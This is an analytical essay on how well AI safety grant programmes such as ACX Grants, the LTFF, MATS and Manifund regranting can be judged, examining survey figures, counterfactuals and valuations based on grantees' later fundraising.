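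Alexander is proudest of the Australian grants. In 2021 he gave $90,000 to a political operative who read his blog, admitting that he did not yet know what to do with him. By late 2022 the grantee and two colleagues had founded a policy institute, and the government had invited them to a national summit on disaster resilience. The institute later changed its leader, renamed itself Good Ancestors, and received another $65,000. In 2025 it told Alexander that it had testified on AI safety to the Australian Senate alongside Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and that it was the only nonprofit to give oral evidence.

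Anyone can check the testimony. The larger claims come from Alexander, who credits the group with getting Australia to sign an international declaration on AI safety and to work with organisations concerned with catastrophic risks. He thinks this goes a substantial way towards paying back the cost of all ACX Grants. The signature is also public, but the group's influence on it is hard to verify, because other countries signed without an ACX grantee lobbying them and outsiders don't know what was said in ministers' offices. Alexander's guess at the effect is modest, a move from the 50th to the 60th percentile of how seriously the government might have taken the risk. He also classes this as an intermediate result, since better policy matters only if it prevents harm.

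The grantee seeking a professorship was a doctoral student at a top university who wanted help with travel and lost income beyond what the universities already paid. He had an offer within a year. He may well have got it anyway, but a grant this small didn't need to raise his chances much to be worthwhile. Neither survey shows how much difference the $5,000 made. If it raised his chances by ten percentage points, Alexander paid the equivalent of $50,000 for an extra AI safety professor. If it raised them by one point, he paid the equivalent of $500,000.

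De Leo's grant is the closest thing in the surveys to an upskilling grant, and he is one of the few grantees who addressed the counterfactual directly. In 2022, when he had an internship at a charity incubator, he told Alexander he was 90% sure that filling in the application was the most pivotal thing he would ever do. He knows better than anyone what his alternatives in Argentina were, so his opinion deserves some weight, though grateful people tend to give their benefactors too much credit. De Leo is the grantee who apparently never got the email, and Alexander learned about his current position without hearing from him.

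The drug-trial team is harder to classify. It wanted to speed up regulators' checks on complicated trials. It reports making its calculations about ten million times more efficient, and regulators in the US and Europe encouraged it to start using the software for supplementary analyses. After OpenAI released GPT-4, the team decided that AI was more urgent. It renamed itself Confirm Labs and studied adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make an AI system misbehave) and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Two of its members later worked on interpretability at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

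Alexander says he almost always approves of moving to AI safety, but he wonders what might have become of the original project. Whether the grant counts as a success depends on what the donor wanted. AI safety gained researchers by accident, which would please a donor who cares most about that field, while a donor who wanted faster drug approval got some software and a paper. Similarly, the political candidate lost his election and then found a job in AI policy. Neither outcome is evidence that Alexander can pick good AI safety grants, because he didn't make either grant for that purpose.

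The 2024 grants were only about a year old at the time of the survey, and there is little evidence on them. Tarbell didn't reply. Alexander found that its fellowship had finished training its first class of seven journalists, but he couldn't find Tarbell Voices, the programme the grant was for. Apart didn't reply either, so he pointed readers to the self-reported impact figures on its website.

According to the 2024 announcement, the workshop already had its funding, and the organisers planned to spend the $40,000 grant on promising research by people who attended. The 2025 update reports that the workshop was a success and links to a write-up, but it doesn't mention any research that the grant paid for. A reader who saw only the update would assume that the grant had paid for the workshop and had succeeded.

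### Alexander's lessons, and his doubts about them

The programme had cost about $3 million across both rounds. Alexander roughly estimated the value of the results as a sanity check, and he leaned towards continuing, though he didn't think the case was overwhelming. He also drew several lessons about whom to fund and explained why each might be wrong.

Advocacy groups impressed Scott Alexander most. He names Good Ancestors, a group with a kidney-donation bill before Congress, and a think tank on US science funding. Only Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, is relevant to AI safety, so donors in that field have a single example to learn from. He also suspects that lobbyists are better than scientists at sounding successful, and that politicians make everyone feel heard without changing anything. Some grantmakers had told him they feared that a seemingly excellent lobbying group they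 had funded was doing net harm by taking attention away from better ones. One commenter objected that people can say this about almost any group and that nobody can evaluate the claim without details.

Alexander was disappointed to find that people with strong credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. His main example is Innovate Animal Ag, which promotes technology that improves the lives of farm animals. Its founder is a former Google engineer, and Open Philanthropy was already funding it. Alexander wondered whether his $100,000 had made much difference to such an obvious choice. The founder replied in the comments that about 90% of the usual animal welfare donors wouldn't fund the group, because it cooperates with the farming industry. He thought he might have raised the money elsewhere, but much more slowly.

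A commenter raised a different problem, that Alexander had partly selected for credentials. Suppose applicants with and without credentials are equally likely to succeed, but he can recognise the good ones only when they have a familiar employer or degree. The credentialled grantees would then do better only because he could judge them more accurately. Sempere's finding about experienced LTFF grantees has a similar weakness.

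Speed was another sign of success. Alexander remembers asking two or three teams for help with something, and the founders of Manifold, a prediction-market site, had built it before some of the others had written back. He counts Manifold among his biggest successes, though not every funder agrees. He says he takes no pleasure in this lesson, because he sometimes needs a week or two to answer an email himself. A commenter pointed out that once applicants know they are being judged on speed, even the bad ones will reply quickly.

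The timing of the surveys also favours fast projects. After one year or three, a website can already have succeeded while a drug is still in trials. Alexander had noticed in 2022 that academia and politics move slowly through no fault of the grantees, so a rule of backing fast people could easily end up excluding slow fields. People who answer emails promptly are also more likely to answer a survey, which makes them look more successful whatever they have achieved.

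Scott Alexander concluded that applicants who wrote well tended to turn out well, and that those who were hard to understand were less likely to. He calls this lesson "really self-serving", since he is a professional writer and might be expected to believe it. He also learned most of what he knows about the results from written updates, in which clear writing could have made grantees seem more productive than they were.

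Finally, Alexander says that when he liked an idea but couldn't see how it would pay off, he was almost always right to worry. He allows that some of these projects may have done good that is hard to measure. A bigger problem with this claim is that people easily remember the doubts that came true. His grant announcements allow a partial check, because he wrote some of his doubts in them at the time.

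The record is mixed. In 2024 Scott Alexander was "a little skeptical" of a $5,000 plan to buy farmland for the people who work it, and a year later the grantee hadn't found a plot. In 2021 he was on the fence about software for valuing land, because counties could ignore even a perfect program. The project became a company, and by 2025 several states were considering bills to allow taxes on land value, but the bill that got furthest, in Maryland, had run out of time. He wrote in 2025 that he should have been able to predict the disappointment of the open-source vaccine project before he funded it. In his 2021 announcement, he had noted that the group had no regulatory approval and probably never would, but he gave four reasons to fund it anyway.

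## Tracing careers: what people funded to enter AI safety do now

Sempere's review and the ACX surveys cover hardly any upskilling grants. These grants rarely produce a project to review, because grantees do the work they put online mostly as practice. Funders who want to know whether the grants succeeded tend to look at where the grantee works afterwards.

Tracing grantees' careers makes sense given the reason for funding them. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF in 2021 and now works at Coefficient Giving, argues that someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend to do AI safety work for the rest of their career nearly doubles what they achieve in a lifetime. Spending the same time on AI safety work themselves would add much less. If that is the case for a grant, most of its value comes from the grantee's later career.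 Careers are also easy to check, because most people list their employer on LinkedIn.

### Which careers count

A reviewer has to decide what counts as working in AI safety. MATS, a training programme that the LTFF has funded, places newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for about three months. When MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024, 78% of those who answered said they were working on alignment. 49% had a job or internship in it, and 29% were doing research on their own. Independent research can be excellent, but no employer has judged the person worth hiring. Counting it is especially awkward for the LTFF, which has been willing to extend grants to people whose first months go well and so could count someone as a success because it was still paying them.

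Results also depend on how long after the programme people are surveyed. When MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025, all six respondents from its fifth programme had published something since taking part, compared with a third of the 18 from the most recent group, who had had much less time. A later survey gives people more time to publish, but it also gives other programmes, employers and friends more time to influence their careers, so less of the credit belongs to the grant.

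Jobs at AI companies are the hardest to classify. Some people go on to work on capabilities, making AI systems more powerful rather than safer. A donor who thinks this work hastens the danger should rate such a career as worse than a grant that achieved nothing. Another donor might give partial credit because the person could later move to a safety team.

Few alumni work on capabilities, but the reported share depends heavily on who is counted. MATS first reported that 7% of its 2024 respondents worked on capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person in 72. The original figure included two people who had finished the programme too late for the survey to cover them and two others who had answered late. Including the two late answers would give 4.1%, which MATS considered misleading because it had excluded other late answers. Alumni on safety teams at AI companies generally described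 their work as safety, though some selected both categories. MATS staff have separately estimated that alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, which would make capabilities about 11% of the two combined.

### Eighteen LTFF grantees in twenty minutes

The LTFF's evidence is a forum comment by calebp, one of its managers, which appears in *All of calebp's Comments + Replies*. He was replying to *Announcing: On Underutilization*, a September 2025 post by Peter Berggren that started a series about people who want to work in AI safety or effective altruism but can't find useful work there. In the comment, calebp wrote that he had just spent about 20 minutes looking up about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the fund. At least 14 were doing work that he considered clearly relevant, and he couldn't quickly find out what the other four were doing.

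He didn't explain how he had picked the 18, when they had received their grants or what jobs they held. How he picked them could matter a lot, because names taken in order from a list may be fairly typical, while people he remembered would tend to be those who had stayed in touch with the field. He also counted work on effective altruism and global catastrophic risks (disasters such as engineered pandemics) as relevant, along with AI safety, so the result isn't a rate of entry into AI safety.

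Fourteen out of 18 is 78%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 91% if the 18 were a random sample of early-career grantees. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for bias in how the names were chosen. The calculation also counts the four unknown people as failures, though all of them might have been doing relevant work that a one-minute search missed.

The 78% isn't directly comparable with the 48% of LTFF grants that Sempere rated as successful as expected or better, because the first figure counts careers and the second counts projects. Someone who abandons a research project and then joins a safety organisation is a success only in the count of careers, while someone who writes a fine paper and then takes a job at a bank is a success only in the count of projects. The outcomes without funding also differ. An unfunded project often doesn't happen, but an unfunded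 person may well still find a career in the field they were trying to enter.

calebp was modest about the check. He wrote that it had moderately reduced his worry about bycatch among LTFF grantees, and that it shouldn't change other people's minds much. He had expected this group to be especially vulnerable. Someone replied that the opposite was more likely, because grantees are the most persistent and accomplished of the people who apply. The reply seems right. The fund turned down between 63% and 81% of applications in the periods for which it published acceptance rates, so people who struggle to find useful work are more likely to be among those it rejected.

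### What the MATS surveys add

MATS has far more data on its alumni. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 of them answered a survey about their work. MATS doesn't give a response rate, but it had trained 446 people by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme, so probably a little over a quarter replied. MATS warns that the respondents lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

The survey's figures on where these people work are hard to reconcile. Its results table covers 106 respondents, split by cohort. The cohorts add up to 101 people (95%) employed by an AI safety organisation and 86 (81%) employed by a frontier laboratory (a company that builds the most advanced AI models), so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. That could happen if MATS counts a safety team at a laboratory as both, but the written summary gives a much lower range for AI safety organisations,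 from 50% to somewhat over 80% depending on the cohort. MATS also treated blank answers as "no", which would lower the percentages. Until MATS explains the categories, none of these numbers is a reliable estimate of how many alumni work in AI safety.

The summary and the table also differ on what alumni credit to the programme. According to the summary, alumni mostly mention professional connections and a stronger CV, and mention skills less often. In the table, better research or technical skills have the most mentions (32), followed by a stronger CV (30), connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The summary is accurate only if the last three are combined, for 75 mentions against 32.

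In judging MATS's effect, it matters whether fellows gained better skills or a better CV and references. Better skills add to the work the field can do, while a better CV or reference helps its owner beat other candidates, which gains the field little if the next candidate was just as good. An LTFF grant also provides much less help with skills, CVs or references than MATS does. Fellows in the summer 2026 programme get a mentor, an office, housing and $12,000 of computing time on top of a $15,000 stipend. A good result for MATS is therefore weak evidence for giving someone a stipend alone.

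| Figure | People counted | What they were doing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| calebp's check, 2025 | About 18 LTFF grantees | Relevant work, broadly defined | At least 78% |
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni who replied | Alignment jobs, internships or independent research | 78% |
| MATS survey, 2025 | 106 alumni who replied | Listed under AI safety organisations | 95% |
| MATS announcement for 2026 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | Working directly in AI safety or security | 80% |

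Three of these figures are close to 80%, but they cover different people and different work, so they don't confirm one another. The 2024 survey had a 46% response rate, so the true share of alumni working on alignment could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of those who didn't respond did, to about 90%, if all of them did. The announcement doesn't explain the method behind its 80%, but the figure may well come from a fuller count, because MATS said in 2024 that it was tracing every alumnus independently.

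### How many would have got there anyway

In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their career. Bergal reports that 60% named a programme or organisation that her team was funding. They most often named university groups (25%) and 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity (20%).

Bergal acknowledges that her team found some respondents through the organisations it was asking about, and that people may have thought of those organisations because they knew who was asking. A survey of people already in the field also misses everyone who joined the same groups and then did something else. The LTFF doesn't appear in her list of common answers, which includes influences named by as few as five people. That might mean the fund changed few careers, but people may also forget to list a grant when a friend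 or a book first gave them the idea of entering the field.

Marius Hobbhahn's career shows that a grant can matter without being the original inspiration. He started doing AI safety research alongside his PhD in 2022 with an LTFF grant, and later founded Apollo Research, which he runs, to test AI models for deception. He told Bergal that personal grants had settled his worries about money and a stable career, and that it was motivating to have someone bet on him. He also said that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS, and credited people who encouraged him and the donors who paid for its launch. If the LTFF, MATS and those donors each count Apollo as a full success, a total of their successes will include it three times.

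In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's talent programmes, including MATS and BlueDot Impact, and posted the results on the EA Forum. None of the 17 had published a comparison with people who hadn't taken part. The programmes that mentioned what participants would have done without them had only asked the participants. Only two programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. BlueDot reported that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define the term or say how many graduates it had counted.

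In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, a finding that especially struck the auditor. People that motivated might well have entered the field anyway, so MATS could be measuring how well it picks people rather than how much it helps them. This is a fair worry, but the 30% is weaker evidence for it than it looks, since alumni may have been willing to come unpaid for the mentor and colleagues. The same answer from someone with an upskilling grant would cast more doubt on the grant's effect, because money is most of what the grant provides.

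Suppose that 60% of applicants would have entered the field without a grant. This figure is invented, because no funder has published a real one. If 78% of grantees enter the field, the grants account for only 18 percentage points of that. A fund that made 100 grants of $30,000 might claim to have paid about $38,000 for each person now in the field, but the grants added only 18 people, at about $167,000 each. They would still be worth making for a fund that values an additional researcher at $250,000. If 70% would have entered anyway, the cost per added person rises to $375,000, and the same fund should not make the grants.

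calebp's sample is too small to show whether the grants helped, even if the true base rate were known. If the 60% were exactly right, his confidence interval would still range from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 31. The base rate also has to describe people as promising as the grantees. A fund tries to choose the strongest applicants, who would presumably do better than the rest even without a grant, so the auditor suggested following applicants who narrowly missed the cut.

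Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, replied that the programme mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers faster, and that it doesn't need to be the only way in. The example leaves out this benefit. If the grants also brought the other 60 people into the field six months sooner, they added 30 years of work. There is some evidence of this effect at MATS, though only from self-reports. In 2024, 10% of respondents said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

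Kidd also wrote that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS. Someone may therefore have made a good comparison privately, although the audit shows that nobody has published one. He agreed that a capable independent team would be better than an internal review, and thought the difficulty was finding people who understood AI safety well enough. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good intends to include one for its next cohort.

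The auditor also argued that even when a grant gets someone a job they wouldn't otherwise have had, the field gains little if the employer would have hired somebody equally good. If that was true of half of the 18 people in the example, the grants added nine people to the field. A commenter pointed out that training programmes also save employers the trouble of finding and assessing candidates, and the auditor accepted this as a benefit. It probably applies less to upskilling grants, since a fund that awards a stipend hasn't watched the person work.

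The objection that matters most for small funders came from someone who selects participants for ML4Good. In a typical group of 15, he expects the best three to do more good than the other 12 combined, and the course is mainly for them. Applicants who narrowly miss the cut are a poor guide to what those three would have done without the course. Another commenter asked about the same imbalance, and the auditor replied that outstanding people are also the most likely to reach the field on their own. That is probably true on average, but a grant settled Hobbhahn's money worries, and he went on to found an organisation. He would count the same as a junior hire in a tally of careers like calebp's.

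## Funders' accounts of selected grants: Manifund's reviews of 2025 and 2026

Manifund has twice reviewed its regranting programme by picking a few grants and describing what happened, without counting outcomes. In 2025 it published Jesse Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?*, which praises three AI safety grants and explains why three others suited regranting less well. In 2026 it listed its best grants so far in *Regranting in 2026*.

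Richardson had recently joined Manifund, so he wasn't defending his own choices, but his employer was raising money for the programme he was reviewing. He calls his opinions low-confidence "hot takes". He looks for early projects that need money quickly, opportunities that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) might miss, and grants that draw on something the regrantor knows and other funders don't.

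### Three grants that Manifund liked

Timaeus, a research group, got $143,200 from four regrantors in 2023 to test developmental interpretability. This approach tries to understand a neural network by studying how structure forms inside it during training, especially during abrupt changes. The group promised in its Manifund proposal to find out within six months whether the approach was viable, and reported no other funding. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who gave $100,000 of the money, had mentored the group's leader, Jesse Hoogland, at MATS. Richardson considers this regranting at its best, because it lets donors benefit from what Hubinger knows about people they have never heard of. Knowing an applicant this well could also make a regrantor too generous to a former student.

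Richardson thinks the six months of exploratory research answered the question the grant was meant to address, since Timaeus published many papers and its main idea about abrupt changes seems to have held up. He admits that he isn't well placed to judge the research himself. In his updates to Manifund, Hoogland (2026) calls the project a major success, but adds that the group still had to make its work useful for alignment as well as for understanding networks.

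The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) later gave Timaeus $500,000. Hoogland is fairly sure that the regrants helped secure it, and Manifund said in its 2025 announcement that the regrantors' public comments probably helped. But Timaeus had already applied to SFF when it posted its proposal, and Richardson thinks it would probably have got the money anyway. He credits Manifund mainly with letting the group start several months sooner.

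ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, got $37,000 from Hubinger and Joel Becker across 2023 and 2024. Its two staff had been working part-time on a budget of $35,000 a year. Becker argued that philanthropists were scared to fund work on China and that advertisers could be nervous too. After the first grant, ChinaTalk's subscribers rose from 26,000 to 51,000 and its team grew to six. It was covering the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most of the West noticed it in January 2025. Richardson, who has traded on prediction markets, says this early warning might have been worth a lot of money to him.

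The ChinaTalk grant is perhaps the one in the two reviews most likely to have changed what the grantee could do, because it was as large as a whole year's budget. The evidence that it helped AI safety is weaker. ChinaTalk had hoped that more funding would pay for a fellow working only on China and AI safety, but Richardson doesn't say whether it hired one. ChinaTalk's audience would probably have grown somewhat anyway as Chinese AI got more attention.

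The third grant was much smaller. Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 to $17,000 to update a survey of AI safety research that he had co-written in 2023. Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd gave $9,000, Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after one of its staff read about the project in a Manifund post, and other donors gave $12,000. The new edition came out in December 2024 and got about half as many upvotes on LessWrong as the first. Leech had also planned a polished version for policymakers, which Open Philanthropy declined to fund, and he didn't produce it. Richardson found the result a bit worse than he had hoped but would still have made the grant. Nanda was less convinced that it was a particularly good grant.

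Manifund retells this story in *Why self-fund your regranting*, a 2026 appeal to donors, without indicating that the result was mixed. The appeal says that Nanda granted $8,000 and that Coefficient Giving then funded "the rest". By Richardson's figures, Coefficient Giving paid $5,000 of about $26,000. The discrepancy is small and probably due to carelessness.

### Three grants that suited regranting less well

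Richardson's other three examples aren't failures, and he had few results to judge them by. Austin Chen, a founder of Manifund, added in a note that some of these grantees are amazing and deserve much more funding. He objects that other funders or individual donors could have supported them just as well. He wants a regrant to resemble an angel investor's early bet on an unknown company, but these looked more like extra money for companies that big investors had already backed.

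Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, to pilot a new benchmark (a standard test of what AI systems can do). Epoch kept the details confidential, so other funders could learn little from the proposal. Open Philanthropy and SFF had already funded Epoch, but not for this project, and Richardson wondered whether that was a bad sign. He also feared that AI companies might use the benchmark to build stronger models, which could make the grant harmful. He cited FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch. Richardson acknowledged that people disagree about this concern and that he didn't know who would own the new benchmark.

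Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to AI Safety and Society, a platform for articles about AI safety that launched as AI Frontiers. It is a project of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and he became the platform's editor-in-chief. The first articles impressed Richardson, but he objected that regranting is for donors who trust Hendrycks to find good work outside the center, since donors who admire the center's own work can give to it directly.

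Hendrycks disputed the choice of example. He pointed out that AI Frontiers was only a couple of weeks old, and said his earlier grant for a benchmark called WMDP would be a better test because it had similar characteristics and more time to produce results. That is a fair point about results, but it doesn't fully answer Richardson, who was asking whether a regrantor's budget should have paid for the project, not whether the project was good. Richardson concedes, though, that if AI Frontiers turns out to matter a lot, how it was funded may seem less important.

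The last of the three grants was $100,000 from Adam Gleave to SaferAI, which works on AI risk management and rates AI companies on it. *TIME* magazine had featured its ratings. Richardson worried that SaferAI's leaders were too inexperienced to grow the organisation as fast as they planned, a concern that Gleave and SaferAI had both raised. He reasoned that more money alone will do less good at an organisation that is also short of management than at one that lacks only money.

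Gleave stood by the grant. He said SaferAI was one of very few policy groups with any traction in the EU and the only one he could think of in France. It also couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money, which limited its funding options. This answers Chen's complaint well, because regranting should support groups that the field's biggest funder can't. Richardson's concern about management was harder to settle because the grant was made only in February 2025.

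Richardson chose the six grants as illustrations, and he judged the second three mostly by who gave the money and who received it. Counting the six as three hits and three misses would therefore give meaningless hit rates of 50% by number of grants and 26% by dollars.

Chen noticed four warning signs in the poor fits: the grant was large ($100,000 or more), it went to an established organisation with plenty of money, it came from a single regrantor, and that regrantor was extremely busy. He cautioned against taking these signs too seriously, because a single large bet is sometimes right, a proven organisation may use extra money better than a new one, most regrants come from one person anyway, and busy people are often busy because they are good at things.

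### The successes of 2026

The oldest regrants were about three years old when Manifund published its second review. The list has six entries, one of which combines two grants.

| Grant | From regrantors | What followed | Other support at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 | Papers, then a merger into Resolution, which got $160 million | None, but two applications pending |
| Rob Long | $7,200 | A paper, then the founding of Eleos AI | About $4,800 from other donors |
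| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | Tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use | None, according to Manifund |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | Widely used research software, then a job at the UK's AI Security Institute | $25,000 from one other donor |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | A test of dangerous knowledge in AI models | Not stated |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | Five full-time staff and new funders | A budget of $35,000 a year |
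| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Growth to about forty people | About $2 million |

These are impressive results for the money, but the organisations' later achievements are weak evidence of how much the grants contributed. For example, Becker paid $60 an hour for 120 hours of Long's time. Long studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for signs relevant to its welfare.

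In a comment on Long's *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Becker wrote that he wanted Long to spend less time on interviews and job applications and more on experiments. He disclosed that he had learned of the opportunity because the two had briefly been housemates. He also wrote that Long didn't need the funding "in some sense", and that he could change only part of what Long did. In his final report, Long called the grant "absolutely clutch" and said it had helped him finish a paper, which has since grown into a small research programme. He was already writing that paper when he got the money, and his report doesn't mention Eleos. The grant probably sped up the research, but it is unclear whether it led to Eleos.

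Neuronpedia and Bloom both succeeded at something other than what the regrantors had funded. Neuronpedia began as a game in which players explained what the parts of an AI model do, and later became a set of research tools. Its founder wrote in an early EA Forum post that a short grant from an effective altruism fund was about to run out, so Manifund's $2,500 was at most part of what kept the project going. Bloom planned to study models that learn from recorded decisions. He told Manifund in a progress report that one line of work went more slowly than he expected and might be redundant. He switched to sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a network's activity into recognisable features, and that work led to his best-known software.

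A reviewer who compared these two grants with their original plans after six months might have judged both disappointing. Regrantors who back capable people and let them change direction deserve some credit when it works. But the later success is much stronger evidence that they picked good people than that they picked good projects.

The WMDP grant paid consultants to help a doctoral student and an undergraduate write roughly 3,600 questions on dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons or attack computers. Manifund calls the result the standard benchmark for research on "unlearning", which tries to remove such knowledge from a trained model. The grant's place among the listed successes supports Hendrycks's objection that it was the better test of his judgement. It also casts doubt on Chen's warning signs, because it was a large grant from one busy regrantor. Apollo partly fits the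 signs too, since it received a large sum when it already had funding. Together these two grants make up about 71% of the money behind the listed successes.

### How an AI system helped to choose them

Manifund's staff asked Claude Cowork, an AI agent made by Anthropic, to review all past regrants and rank the best in retrospect. They thought it did a pretty good job. The six entries on their list are its top five picks and its eighth, and they don't explain in the post why they skipped the sixth and seventh.

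An AI agent can go through hundreds of grants at little cost, while Sempere had to search for each grantee by hand. The agent may also notice good grants that the staff had forgotten, and it stops them from simply listing their favourites, although they still decided which of its choices to publish.

The ranking is much less useful as evidence that the choices were right. Manifund doesn't give its instructions or criteria in the post, or describe any check by people who know the research. An AI agent working from public information will tend to favour grantees with famous partners, large fundraising rounds and a lot of press coverage, and, like Sempere's searches, it would probably miss work done in private. Since Manifund asked for the best grants, even a perfect ranking would leave the failures at the bottom of a spreadsheet. Manifund could have used the same tool to give every grant a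 rough verdict, which would have been more informative for donors.

Manifund's review of 2023 offers a partial check on how it selected grants for the 2026 list. That review rated Manifund's regranting 7 out of 10 for people with large budgets and 8 out of 10 for those with small ones, and highlighted six grants. Only two of the six, Timaeus and Bloom, reappear on the 2026 list. One of the other four was for biosecurity, so it wouldn't belong there. Another was $400,000 for computing and other costs of alignment research that Ethan Perez of Anthropic was supervising, which is more than any grant on the list. It may have gone well, but the 2026 post doesn't mention it.

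Timaeus had a second project on the site, which the 2026 post leaves out. Timaeus asked for $670,000 to pursue four lines of research and got $80,680. In August 2026 Hoogland reported that the group had not done one of the four, hadn't built the detector it planned for another, and had dropped a planned publication from a third, though some of those ideas went into a different paper. The fourth led to two papers. That isn't a bad result for an eighth of the money requested, and it is more typical of research than the outcome of the first grant.

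### Can a few successes prove the programme's value?

The seven grants went to seven of 201 projects and total about $741,000, or 15% of the $5.1 million Manifund has paid out through regranting. These figures don't establish a success rate, because it would be 3.5% if every other project failed but could be far higher if Manifund left out many good projects to keep the post short.

Manifund's hits-based argument doesn't depend on a hit rate, but donors can check whether the successes were valuable enough to justify all the grants. If the other 194 projects achieved nothing, the seven successes must have produced about $6.90 of value for every dollar they received. This is a little harsh on Manifund, since $2.0 million of the total went out from April 2025 onwards and those grants have had little time to succeed. Leaving them out reduces the required value to about $4.20 per dollar.

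Only value that depended on the grants counts towards that bar. Manifund's main example is Timaeus, for which it claims a 53-fold return based on later fundraising. Apollo better shows how hard it is to tell what depended on the grants, because it received the most money and its other funding is unusually well documented in public.

Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn's organisation, asked Manifund for about $600,000 in its 2023 application, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*. When Chen pressed for details, Apollo Research replied that it had about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from SFF and less than $200,000 from others. That was enough to run the existing team for about a year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) confirms its grant of $1,535,480.

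So Apollo would have existed without Manifund, and the regrants made up about 13 or 14% of its early money. Apollo expected each hire to cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year, so $335,000 paid for one or two more researchers for a year. To meet the bar, those hires would have to be worth between $1.4 million and $2.3 million. They might have been, if one of them was essential to an important result, but Manifund didn't report what they did in either of its reviews. Apollo closed the project on Manifund's site after, in its words, "forgetting about it for a long time". It linked to Apollo Research (2024), an overview of its work, which includes testing AI companies' models before release.

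Apollo made a serious argument that the money mattered more than this. It said that several funders had held back because each expected another to cover the gap, and that a longer runway would help it hire experienced people who avoid insecure jobs. Chen later remembered regrantors playing a "game of chicken" over Apollo and Timaeus, in which everyone thought the groups were obviously good but nobody wanted to spend their own budget on them. But Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a further $2,178,700, so the biggest funder was eventually willing to pay for growth. The regrants may mostly have let Apollo grow sooner.

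The regrantors' comments from 2023 help in judging the decision itself. Hubinger, who had also mentored Hobbhahn, worried that Apollo was growing too fast and that a small lab might not get access to the most advanced models, though Apollo did get it. Marcus Abramovitch said he would bet that Apollo would outperform most grants per dollar within two years, but he thought this would be very hard to measure. Of such comments, Manifund revisits only Becker's on Long in its 2026 review.

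If the Apollo grant only earned back its cost, the other six would need to return almost 12 times their own cost to cover the full $5.1 million, which is possible for small early grants. Manifund acknowledges that Apollo is less exciting than some of the others because bigger funders funded it first.

### Reviews that ask for money

Both posts are also appeals for donations. Richardson's invites readers to fund the 2025 programme, and the 2026 post opens by announcing a fundraising campaign. Manifund wanted at least $2 million, preferably $5 million, and asked donors to contribute 5% towards its running costs. It therefore had a reason to choose stories that would persuade donors, and the 2026 post includes no failures. Richardson's review is less selective, because it includes a disappointing result, names grants he was less excited about and prints objections from the people who made those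 grants.

The successes also affect who gets the next budgets. Manifund said it would like Hoogland, Long, Bloom and ChinaTalk's founder as regrantors, along with many of the people who had funded them. It credited Hendrycks with both WMDP and AI Frontiers, without repeating Richardson's reservations about the second. It also said it was happy with every past regrantor, with one joking exception, which tells a donor very little about which of them should get more money.

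## Valuing past grants by what grantees raised later

Donors get no shares in the projects they fund, but Manifund and Scott Alexander have both estimated what such shares would be worth, based on the money grantees later raised. Manifund did this for its first grant to Timaeus, and Alexander for the start-ups among his ACX grantees. Each estimate was well above what the funder's whole programme had cost.

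### The Timaeus calculation

Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors and $455,000 from SFF. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The calculation in Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it had been a start-up:

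1. Credit Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, which is $32 million.
2. Divide that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023, for a 53-fold return.
3. Multiply the regrantors' $143,000 by 53, which gives $7.6 million.
4. Compare this with the $5.2 million that Manifund has spent on all its regranting.

Manifund says it counts all donations in a calendar year as one funding round and assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of its "impact equity" every year. Impact equity is imaginary ownership of the good a charity does, which lets Manifund turn donations into a valuation. For example, if donors had bought 10% of Timaeus for $599,700 in 2023, the whole of it would have been worth about $6 million. If donors had bought another 10% for $32 million in 2026, it would have been worth $320 million, or 53 times as much. Any other constant percentage gives the same ratio.

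The 20% is a guess at how much credit Timaeus deserves. Manifund says roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute, but it cut Timaeus's share to 20% in case Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, deserved much of the credit. If the share is below about 14%, the grant doesn't repay the programme. A lower share is plausible, since Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes Resolution as "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving". If Coefficient Giving would have given Irving's team $150 million without Timaeus, for example, Timaeus added only $10 million, or 6%.

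Manifund also counts money that Resolution may never receive. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. A 20% share of the certain part gives a 36-fold return, or $5.15 million, just short of what Manifund spent.

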